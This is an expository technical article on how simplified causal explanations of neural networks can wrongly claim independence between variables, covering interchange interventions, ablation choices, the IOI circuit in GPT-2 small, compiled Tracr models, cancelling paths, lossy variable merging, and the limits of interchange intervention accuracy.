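# Spurious Independence Claims in High-Level Causal Explanations of Neural Networks

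## Background: treating a neural network as a causal model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs through its weights and its activations (the numbers its parts pass to one another as it processes an input). Researchers in this field usually report a finding as something much smaller than the network, such as a diagram with a handful of variables or a list of a few dozen components out of hundreds or thousands. The small size makes the finding readable, but it also means that the explanation omits most of the network, so researchers need a way to tell whether the omitted parts matter.

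Omitting an arrow from A to B amounts to claiming that changing A does not change B, and omitting a component amounts to claiming that the task does not depend on it. These are independence claims, and they are spurious when they hold in the explanation but fail in the network. Some error is normal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, estimates that a circuit (the listed components and the connections between them) typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. It adds that components outside the circuit may still handle edge cases or keep the computation robust. The practical issue is therefore how large the error is, and whether the usual tests would reveal it.

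### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

Testing an independence claim requires a common language for the network and its explanation, which causal models provide. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. The mechanisms determine the arrows between variables. There is an arrow from Y to X if changing Y changes X for at least one fixed setting of all the other variables.

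A neural network fits this definition without modification. Its activations are the variables, and its weights and activation functions make up the mechanisms. Researchers can measure and set every variable exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. The network described this way is called the low-level model. The explanation is a second causal model with far fewer variables, called the high-level model.

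A standard example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). A network receives three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and always outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it first computes S₁ = x + y, carries z along unchanged as w, and then computes the output S₂ = S₁ + w. This high-level model has no arrow from z to S₁. A rival hypothesis is that the network adds y and z first. Both hypotheses give the right total on every input, so checking outputs cannot decide between them.

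An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and recomputes everything downstream. On the input (1, 2, 3), the high-level model normally outputs 6, but if we force S₁, the sum of the first two numbers, to be 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same to the network, we need an alignment, which is a map from each high-level variable to the activations that stand for it. Suppose we guess that a group of neurons L₁ stands for S₁. We then need to know which activation values at L₁ mean "nine". The easiest way to find out is to run the network on an input whose first two numbers add up to nine, then copy the activations at L₁ into the run on (1, 2, 3). This operation is called an interchange intervention.

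1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L₁. On this input S₁ is 9.
2. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L₁ with the recorded activations.
3. Let the rest of the network finish, and compare its output with the 12 that the high-level model gives under the matching intervention.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 15 would suggest that L₁ already holds the total of all three numbers, so z does affect it. If the output stayed at 6, L₁ would have made no difference on this pair of inputs. An output of 9 would be ambiguous, because L₁ could carry only x (4 + 2 + 3) or only y (1 + 5 + 3). An introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which separates these two cases. The output would then be 14 under the hypothesis, 12 if L₁ carried only x, and 11 if it carried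 only y.

One successful interchange is therefore weak evidence. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues requires the network and the high-level model to agree for every combination of base and source. With three digits, that means a million combinations for S₁ alone, plus a corresponding test for w. If the two models agree in every case, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network, meaning that each intervention on a high-level variable has a counterpart in the network with the same result. For networks of realistic size, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interchanges on which the two models agree.

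### Transformers, circuits and ablation

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, then passes through a series of layers, each with several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head assigns a weight to each token so far (it "attends" to the tokens with high weights) and brings information from them to the current position. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

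Neither kind of component overwrites the stream. Each reads the stream's current value and adds its own output, so that, as Barez and colleagues write it out with normalisation steps omitted,

stream after layer ℓ = initial encoding + sum over layers 1 to ℓ of (attention output + MLP output).

At the end the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

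Because every output stays in the sum, a component in the first layer can directly influence one in the last. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the resulting graph, which is dense. Its nodes are components, and an edge joins two nodes whenever the output of one can contribute to the input of the other. A circuit is a sparse subgraph that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour, and its complement, which is usually large, is everything outside it. The models in the study have 234 to 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLPs, and more than 200,000 if one counts individual MLP neurons.

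Interchange interventions also apply to transformers, where they are usually called activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another prompt, and records how some readout changes (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*). The readout is often a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one.

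To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it: they replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. There are three common choices for this value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, since later components may rely on the component's average output as a fixed offset, and removing that offset can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input drawn at random, which makes it an interchange intervention with a random source.

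Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its normal range of activations than zero ablation does, but they also remove less information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference sentence contains a name in the same place, ablation erases which name it was but not the fact that there was one. The reference set is therefore part of the independence claim, because a component that "does not matter" under mean ablation is one whose variation over those inputs does not matter.

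### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit in a trained language model performs a grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not with "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

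One simple way to solve the task is to collect the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, tracing which heads influenced the answer and then which heads influenced those. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
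| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repeated name by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
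| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out |

The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and each head belongs to the circuit only at the positions where it performs its function.

They had to choose the reference set for their ablations carefully, because every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, and averaging over such sentences would have preserved the signal the circuit depends on. They used sentences built from the same templates but with three different names, and averaged within each template to keep grammatical information at each position constant. With everything outside the circuit ablated in this way, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

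"Complement" here covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running. Knocking out any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The published circuit is therefore an account of which heads matter while the MLPs are intact, not a claim that 26 heads can do the task alone.

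This result is old and concerns a model far smaller than current ones, but it is still the one researchers test most. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour inside a model, and as the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. The paper attributes this standing to the way Wang and colleagues worked, by hand and with knockouts of whole groups of heads, which is no longer standard practice. Developers of automated circuit-finding methods have used the published circuit as a reference answer, and Kadu and colleagues used it in November 2026 to test whether a head's measured effect stays the same when another head changes. The circuit is valuable because it has been checked so much, but it doesn't show how often circuits in much larger models would survive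 the same checks.

### Models whose structure is known

Even for IOI, nobody knows the correct explanation, so proposed explanations can't be compared with it. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by building a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to attention heads and MLPs. Because the transformer is compiled from the program, the programmer knows which variables the transformer computes, where it stores them and which of them depend on which.

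One of their compiled models computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP writes an indicator variable that is 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer averages that variable over the positions so far. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 encode the input, one holds the indicator, and one holds the fraction. Because the architecture has to alternate between attention and MLP layers, the model also contains an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing. If an interpretability method finds a role for that last MLP, anyone can verify that the finding is wrong.

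Compiled transformers provide this certainty, but they are unrealistically tidy compared with trained networks. The compiler gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use, and it omits the normalisation steps of ordinary transformers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of 129 compiled programs, the effect of patching a component never measurably depended on the state of the rest of the model, and they conclude that these benchmarks probably do not reflect conditions in real transformers. A method that goes wrong on a Tracr model has a serious problem, but success there may not carry over to GPT-2. Later work has tried to narrow the gap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 86 programs whose developers trained compressed transformers to respond to interventions as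 the uncompressed versions do.

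## What a simplified causal model says is independent

A simplified causal diagram of a neural network implies that variables not joined by an arrow have no direct effect on each other. It also implies that each variable can change without altering how the others work, and that whatever the diagram leaves out makes no difference. Readers often also assume that the effects of the parts add together, although no causal diagram implies that. Each of these four claims needs its own test, because a network can satisfy one and violate another.

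### No direct effect

Let F_B(a, r) be the mechanism that computes a variable B from the value a of another variable, A, and the values r of all the rest. Leaving out the arrow from A to B amounts to claiming that

F_B(a, r) = F_B(a′, r) for every a, a′ and r.

In the three-digit adder, the missing arrow from z to S₁ means that S₁ equals x + y whatever the value of z. A single set of values that breaks the equation refutes this claim, and proving it by testing requires checking every possible set.

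The equation concerns only direct effects. If A changes M and M changes B, then A affects B, but the diagram is still right to have no arrow from A to B. Interpretability researchers often make this kind of claim when they say that an input affects the output only through a named mediator M. The claim implies that changing the input while holding M fixed does not change the output.

A small example network from Geiger and colleagues shows how such a claim can fail. The network outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden neuron holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and zero otherwise, another does the same for x₂ − x₁, and a third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three. It would be false to claim that the inputs affect the output only through the two difference neurons, because the inputs (5, 3) and (7, 5) both set those neurons to 2 and 0 but produce outputs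 of 5 and 7. When Geiger and colleagues remove the third neuron from their description, they replace it with arrows from x₁ and x₂ straight to the output. Without those arrows, the simplified model would imply a spurious independence.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the model keeps. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) makes this explicit for models in which every effect is a weighted sum of its causes. A path between two kept variables counts as direct if it runs only through omitted variables, and the high-level model needs an arrow for it.

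### Separate mechanisms

An intervention that sets one variable A to a constant is supposed to leave the mechanism F_B, the rule that determines B, unchanged for every other variable B. Geiger and colleagues derive two properties from this. If we set two different variables, the order makes no difference, and if we set the same variable twice, only the second setting counts.

In the high-level model, changing A leaves B unchanged by definition. In the network, whether this holds depends on the alignment, because the activations that stand for A may also carry part of B. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two neurons that store two binary values, x₁ and x₂, in axes tilted by 20 degrees. The first neuron holds 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, and the second holds −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. Suppose we treat the first neuron as x₁ and copy its value from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0). If we then undo the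 tilt, the stored values are about 0.88 and 0.32 instead of the intended 1 and 0. Rotating the axes back before the intervention avoids this error, because each value then has its own direction.

Even a good match on outputs may not show whether the mechanisms correspond one by one. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, point out that the usual definitions compare the results of interventions, such as the output after someone sets a variable. They define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which also requires each high-level mechanism to correspond to its own piece of the low-level model. They leave open how often the abstractions people use meet this standard.

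### Irrelevance of whatever the model leaves out

Most of a network's activations have no counterpart in the explanation. Geiger and colleagues group all of these together as "forgotten". A variable can be forgotten in two ways, and each commits the explanation to different claims.

The weaker way to forget a variable is to let it run as usual and leave it out of the high-level model. One example network decides whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has one variable for whether each pair matches, and both variables align with neurons in the first hidden layer. The later hidden neurons are all forgotten, but they compare the two results, so the network would fail if we froze them.

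Circuit research usually makes the stronger claim that we could change the omitted parts without consequence. Write out(x; u) for the output on input x when the complement is in state u. The claim is that

out(x; u) = out(x; u′) for every input x and every two states u, u′ in some agreed set.

The choice of ablation determines the agreed set. Mean ablation tests a single replacement state, while resample ablation tests many. Which parts belong to the complement matters just as much. For the IOI circuit, the complement included attention heads but no MLPs.

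### Additivity

Suppose two components, A and B, both feed into an output. Their effects are additive if the loss from removing both equals the loss from removing A alone plus the loss from removing B alone. Any difference is an interaction effect. The diagram A → output ← B is the same whether or not the effects are additive, because an arrow shows that a variable matters but not how it combines with others. In the table, A and B both start at 1, and removing one sets it to 0.

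| Rule for the output | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 if both A and B are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 if either A or B is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 if A equals B | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A common way to find a circuit is to remove components one at a time, rank them by the resulting loss, and keep the highest-ranked ones. This assumes that a group's effect is about the sum of its members' individual effects. Under the "either" rule, both components score zero, so a researcher who trusts the ranking discards both and loses the entire output. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example in a trained model.

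Transformer components add their outputs to the residual stream, which can make additivity seem like a safer assumption than it is. Later heads and MLPs process the stream nonlinearly, so two contributions that sum exactly in the stream can still interact in their effect on the answer.

### Statistical independence and cancelling paths

These claims are about what happens under intervention. Statistical independence, by contrast, is a property of data. A and B are statistically independent over a set of inputs if knowing one gives no information about the other. A neural network is usually deterministic, so whether A and B are statistically independent depends only on which inputs are chosen and on the network's mechanisms.

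Neither causal nor statistical independence implies the other. If someone tests the adder only on triples in which z equals x, S₁ and z are correlated, although neither affects the other. Under the last rule in the table, if A and B are independent fair coin flips, the output is 1 half the time whatever A is. A and the output are therefore statistically independent, even though changing A while B stays fixed always changes the output.

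Researchers who infer causal graphs from data need some assumption to connect the two, and the usual one is called faithfulness: variables are independent in the data only where the graph's structure requires it. This has little to do with circuit faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. The standard way to violate faithfulness in the causal sense is for two paths to cancel, and the example that Massidda and colleagues gave in 2024 does this with four variables. With noise terms omitted,

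X₂ = X₁, X₃ = −X₁, X₄ = X₂ + X₃.

If X₁ rises from 0 to 5, X₂ rises to 5, X₃ falls to −5, and X₄ stays at 0. The total effect of X₁ on X₄ is 1 − 1 = 0, so a model with only X₁ and X₄ has no arrow between them. If we hold X₂ at 0 and raise X₁ to 5 again, X₄ drops to −5. If we hold X₃ at 0 instead, X₄ rises to 5. X₄ therefore depends on X₁ through both X₂ and X₃, but the two effects are equal and opposite, so they cancel when neither variable is held fixed.

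Testing the small model only with interventions on its own variables would never reveal this. The version in the paper keeps one more variable, X₅, which both X₁ and X₄ affect. Massidda and colleagues prove that the resulting three-variable model is an exact abstraction, meaning it gives the right answer for every intervention on the variables it contains. A circuit-style test would not help either. Because the system violates causal faithfulness, we could delete both paths without changing X₄ on any input, and the remaining circuit would be perfectly faithful in the interpretability sense.

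Work on linear abstractions excludes such cases by assumption. In *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026) require that the low-level and high-level models both be faithful, and that no paths cancel in the joint model formed by adding the high-level variables to the low-level graph. The second requirement is needed because the map between the levels can itself produce a cancellation. In their example, X₁ raises X₂ and X₃ equally, and nothing cancels in the low-level model. But X₁ has no effect on a high-level variable defined as X₂ − X₃. The high-level model then shows two unconnected variables and passes every test on them, although Massidda and colleagues say it is neither faithful nor interpretable.

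If cancellation is excluded, a path through omitted variables always produces an arrow in the high-level model, so a missing arrow is strong evidence that there is no path. This has been proved only for linear models, and whether similar conditions hold for nonlinear models such as neural networks is an open question. Exact cancellation requires weights that match exactly, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Partial cancellation is a more realistic concern, since training can produce components that work against each other. In the IOI circuit, for example, the negative name movers lower the same scores that the name movers raise. A small total effect may therefore be the sum of two large opposing effects.

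### Merging variables and values

Explanations also shrink a network by merging several activations into one variable, or many values into one. This is often what makes an explanation good. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird is trained to peck at anything red. An explanation that separated crimson from scarlet would include a difference that doesn't affect whether the bird pecks.

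Merging goes wrong when the things merged have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state the requirement as the abstract invariance condition. Let τ be the map from low-level to high-level values, and let F compute every low-level variable from the current ones, with the same background noise each time. The condition is that

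if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(F(v₁)) = τ(F(v₂)).

Two low-level states may share a high-level description only if their effects also share one. Total cholesterol violates this condition because it is the sum of HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it, so increasing total cholesterol by 10 has no definite effect on heart disease. Calories, an example from Xia and Bareinboim (2024), *Neural Causal Abstractions*, are a less obvious case. At 4 calories per gram of carbohydrate and 9 per gram of fat, a meal of 90 grams of carbohydrate and a meal of 40 grams of fat each contain 360 calories. A study of body mass can safely replace the nutrients with a calorie count only if the body responds to both meals in the same way.

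In linear models, if a high-level variable is a weighted sum of low-level ones, the condition requires their effects on anything downstream to be in the same ratio as their weights. HDL and LDL have equal weights and opposite effects, so no single number can describe the effect of their total. Massidda and colleagues (2024) also describe a chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃, in which someone merges X₁ and X₂. Changing X₁ while holding X₂ fixed changes the merged variable but not X₃, so an arrow from the merged variable to X₃ would be wrong. But changing X₂ does change X₃, so leaving the arrow out would also be wrong.

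An interchange intervention can expose this kind of failure, but only if the researcher tests multiple source inputs that give a high-level variable the same value. Those inputs may still produce different activations. If copying one set of activations leads to a different output than copying another, the variable has merged states that affect the rest of the network differently.

### Dependences and confounding that the map creates

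A lossy map can also make the original arrows insufficient. Xia and Bareinboim's main example has two insurance companies and three plans. The company influences which plan a customer gets, and the plan alone determines the chance that a claim is approved, which is 90% under plans 1 and 3 and 10% under plan 2. The low-level graph is company → plan → approval, with no arrow from company to approval.

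An analyst now merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap" and calls plan 3 "expensive". Among its cheap customers, the first company has 80% on plan 1 and 20% on plan 2, and the second company has the reverse. If "give the customer a cheap plan" means drawing one according to the company's usual mix, the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second, so approval depends on the company even when the plan category is fixed. An analyst who reuses the old graph for the two categories wrongly asserts an independence that held for the original three plans. Xia and Bareinboim therefore add an arrow from company to approval.

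Sometimes an arrow is not enough, because the map has created confounding, meaning a hidden common cause of two variables. Suppose that the plan also affects how long customers wait for a decision. Merging plans 1 and 2 hides the difference between them, but that difference still affects both the waiting time and the approval. The two will therefore be associated among customers on the cheap plans, although neither causes the other. Xia and Bareinboim's rule is to join the two variables with a two-headed arrow, the standard sign for a hidden common cause.

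Leaving out a variable can do the same. If X₁ affects both X₂ and X₃ and the high-level model keeps only X₂ and X₃, they are confounded in that model, even though the low-level model has no hidden causes. For linear models, assuming the noise terms don't cancel, Massidda and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that the high-level model is free of confounding if and only if no omitted variable reaches two different high-level variables along paths that pass only through omitted variables.

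A transformer will rarely meet that condition, since an early component can feed into almost every later one. Confounding misleads researchers who infer effects from correlations between activations across inputs. It is much less of a problem for experiments that set an activation directly, because the intervention disconnects the activation from whatever normally determines it.

### A definition of spurious independence

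The cancellation example shows why the statement "A does not affect B" is incomplete. Whether it is true can depend on what else we hold fixed, which inputs we consider, and how small an effect we ignore, so a usable definition has to specify all three.

Let D be a set of inputs, I a set of interventions on the network, and ε a tolerance in the units of B. Suppose that, according to the explanation, A does not affect B under the interventions that match those in I. This independence is spurious relative to D, I and ε if, on some input in D, two interventions in I that differ only in the value they give A make the network's values of B differ by more than ε.

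For the cancelling paths, let ε be 0.1. If the set I contains only interventions on X₁, the independence of X₄ is genuine, because X₄ never changes. If I also includes holding X₂ fixed, the independence is spurious once X₁ can take two values more than 0.1 apart. If we restrict X₁ to values within 0.05 of zero, the independence is no longer spurious at this tolerance. These verdicts are consistent. An author can correctly write that changing X₁ doesn't change X₄ in the intact system, but would be wrong to write that nothing in the computation of X₄ uses X₁.

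The opposite error is an invented dependence, where A affects B in the explanation but no such pair of interventions changes B by more than ε. Methods that learn an alignment can also produce this error. It is harder to prove than a spurious independence, which takes only one counterexample, because it requires showing that nothing in the whole set of inputs and interventions produces an effect larger than ε.

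This definition uses the worst case, whereas most scores in practice are averages. Geiger and colleagues' framework for approximate abstraction allows either, because the researcher chooses the distance measure, the probability distribution over interventions, and the statistic that summarises the distances. They note that an earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues used the maximum. An effect can be within tolerance on average but exceed it in the worst case. If an effect of size 1 occurs on 1% of interventions, its average is 0.01, which is within a tolerance of 0.1, but its maximum is 1.

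### When leaving out a weak dependence is fair

Few effects in a trained network are exactly zero. If every nonzero effect got an arrow, the diagram would be about as dense as the network, so an explanation has to omit some weak dependences. Omitting one is fair when its effect stays small on all the inputs and interventions the explanation is supposed to cover, and when the author says what "small" means.

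Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a model that adds only multiples of ten stands in for ordinary addition. The model's error is 10 when the last digits of the two numbers sum to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and 0 otherwise. The average error is therefore 4.5, although no single case has that error. The simplified model treats the last digits as irrelevant to the number of tens in the total. That is a reasonable simplification for totals in the millions, but for totals below 50 it is false in almost half the cases.

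Weak effects can also accumulate. Suppose an explanation omits 1,000 components, each of which shifts the logit difference by 0.003 and so passes a tolerance of 0.01. If their effects add and have the same sign, together they shift it by 3, which is most of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI task. Testing omitted components separately justifies omitting all of them only if their effects add and the sum is small.

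A small error on one quantity also does not show that the explanation has the right variables. Massidda and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion about effect estimates from simulations in which an algorithm had to recover the hidden high-level variables that confounded a known cause and a known outcome. When the algorithm got the variables wrong, it usually split one true variable into several. Its estimates of the effect on the outcome still had only small errors, because the split variables together accounted for the same confounding.

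A model's intended use matters most for dependences that are weak only under normal conditions. Philosophers of causation discuss this as stability, or how reliably a cause produces its effect as background conditions change. An account of how the intact network answers ordinary prompts can leave out a component that does nothing while another is working. Leaving it out is a serious mistake if someone plans to disable the other component and expects the behaviour to disappear.

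## Interchange intervention accuracy and what it leaves untested

Constructive abstraction fails if even one intervention on a high-level variable changes another that should not depend on it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares fewer variables and averages over cases, so it can be high despite such failures.

### Exact abstraction

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from an exact definition that Beckers and Halpern had worked out earlier. It needs two maps. As before, τ translates a complete state of the network into a complete high-level state, and a second map, ω, does the same for interventions. Let L(u, i) be the state of the network on input u after intervention i, and let H(u, j) be the state of the high-level model on the same input after intervention j. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if

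τ(L(u, i)) = H(u, ω(i)) for every input u and every allowed intervention i.

In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and then run the high-level model.

The definition covers only allowed interventions because many interventions on a network have no high-level counterpart. If four neurons together represent A, setting two of them usually doesn't determine the value of A, so ω is undefined. The abstraction is constructive if each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, no two groups overlap, and τ computes each high-level variable from its group alone. The forgotten variables form one more group.

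Both sides of the equation are complete high-level states, so the relation also tests whether missing arrows are correct. If A has no effect on B in the high-level model, then after an intervention on the neurons for A, the neurons for B must still translate to B's earlier value. Otherwise the equation fails, even if the output is right. The relation also covers interventions on several variables at once. Beckers and colleagues consider this important because variables sometimes act together, and two models may differ only under interventions on more than one variable.

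### Approximate abstraction

High-level models in science rarely meet this standard, and Beckers and colleagues argue that most are only approximate abstractions. Their running example is a climate model that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific to two variables, with one state of the temperature variable corresponding to El Niño. The model's predictions are informative but not exact.

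To measure the error, they choose a distance between high-level states and apply it to the two sides of the equation. This gives one error for each combination of input and intervention, and they define several ways to summarise these errors. A high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if the summary is at most α. The table compares three of these summaries with IIA.

| Version | Over inputs | Over network interventions that implement the same high-level one | Over high-level interventions |
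|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Maximum | Maximum | Maximum |
| Probabilistic | Average | Maximum | Maximum |
| With an intervention distribution | Average | Average | Maximum |
| IIA | Average | Average | Average |

The intervention distribution in the third version gives the probability of each low-level implementation of a high-level intervention. Someone could bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost never do that, so a model of room temperature can give that case very little weight. Interchange interventions can also implement the same high-level intervention in different ways, because source inputs that give a high-level variable the same value can produce different activations. Sampling source inputs at random therefore amounts to choosing an intervention distribution.

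This third version still takes the maximum over high-level interventions, so a model that is badly wrong about one of them scores badly. IIA averages over these interventions too.

The distance is also a choice, which Beckers and colleagues leave open because researchers care about different variables. Someone who doesn't care about a variable can give it a weight of zero, and IIA effectively does this for every variable except the output.

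### The formula for IIA

The standard formula appears in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Take a high-level variable A, aligned with the activations a. Let u be the base input, s the source input and n the number of possible inputs. Then

IIA(A) = (1/n²) × Σ over all pairs (u, s) of 1[ H(u; A ← A(s)) = L(u; a ← a(s)) ].

Here H(u; A ← A(s)) is the high-level model's output on u when A takes the value it has on s. L(u; a ← a(s)) is the network's answer after the matching interchange. The bracket equals 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. If the source always equals the base, the interchange changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy against the high-level model.

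Unlike constructive abstraction, the formula doesn't check the value of any intermediate variable after the interchange, and it tests each variable in a reduced model. The 2022 paper forms this model by removing every other intermediate variable and folding its computation into the remaining variables. Suppose an explanation has intermediate variables A and B with no arrow between them. Each is tested in a model that lacks the other, so neither model represents the absence of that arrow.

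### Correct on every input, with an IIA of 81.25%

The 2022 paper illustrates the formula with a tiny network that computes "x₁ AND x₂". The explanation has two intermediate variables, V₁ = x₁ and V₂ = x₂, and outputs V₁ AND V₂. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂.

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is greater than zero.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Answer |
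|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

All four outputs are correct. If we take (0, 1) as the base and copy h₁ from the source (1, 0), then under the explanation V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ is already 1, so the output should be true. But the network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs false.

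Each hidden unit has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interchanges in total. The network's output differs from the explanation's on six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. This score is less impressive than it looks, because the explanation's output is "true" in only eight of the 32 cases and the network matches it in just two of those. A rule that always output "false" would score 75%.

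The errors come from a spurious independence. According to the explanation, V₁ does not depend on x₂, but h₁ rises by 0.05 when x₂ changes from 0 to 1. Likewise, h₂ rises by 0.05 when x₁ changes from 0 to 1. The two main weights sum to 0.95, so the network gets (1, 1) right only because these two contributions raise the total above 1. An interchange that removes either contribution produces the wrong answer.

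Geiger and colleagues use the example to introduce interchange intervention training, which performs interchanges on the network during training and uses the high-level model's output as the correct answer. In the example, one training step raises the main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly adjusts the output layer, after which all 32 interchanges agree. Geiger and colleagues prove that when the training loss reaches zero, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network in the sense their formula measures.

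The weights of 0.05 are still there after that step, so the raw value of h₁ still depends on x₂ as well as x₁. If we count any value above 0.25 as 1, h₁ depends only on x₁, and the high-level model is an exact abstraction on these four inputs. An IIA of 100% supports the explanation only under this coarser reading of h₁.

### A missing arrow that hardly affects the score

In that example, an input affected the wrong variable. A dependence between two intermediate variables can be harder to find. Let x, y and z be independent fair bits, and compare the following explanation and network.

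| | First variable | Second variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A = x AND y | B = z | A OR B |
| Network | a = x AND y | b = z OR a | a OR b |

The alignment pairs a with A and b with B. The explanation has no arrow from A to B, but in the network b depends on a. The explanation and the network both output 1 exactly when z is 1 or when x and y are both 1, so their outputs agree on all eight inputs.

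First, swap a. The network recomputes b from the new value of a and outputs

a(s) OR z(u) OR a(s) = a(s) OR z(u).

This is the same as the explanation's output, so the IIA for A is 100%.

The next intervention swaps b. The value copied from the source is z(s) OR a(s), so the network outputs a(u) OR z(s) OR a(s), while the explanation gives a(u) OR z(s). These outputs differ only if a(u) = 0, z(s) = 0 and a(s) = 1, which has probability 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/32. The IIA for B is therefore 29/32, or 90.6%.

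Finally, we swap a again, but we read b instead of the output. Before the swap, b is z(u) OR a(u), and afterwards it is z(u) OR a(s). It changes if z(u) = 0 and a(u) differs from a(s). This has probability 1/2 × (2 × 1/4 × 3/4) = 3/16, but under the explanation b should never change.

| Test | Share of the 64 pairs that contradict the explanation |
|---|---|
| Swap a, compare outputs | 0 |
| Swap b, compare outputs | 6 (9.4%) |
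| Swap a, check whether b changes | 12 (18.75%) |

The first test misses b's dependence on a because that dependence is redundant. Whenever a turns b on, a has already turned the output on by itself. Adding the missing arrow to the explanation, so that B = z OR A, still gives 100% on the first test. The second test does distinguish the two explanations, because only the corrected one scores 100% on it. But we can't tell from a score of 90.6% which arrow is missing, and many researchers would accept that score as a good result for a trained network.

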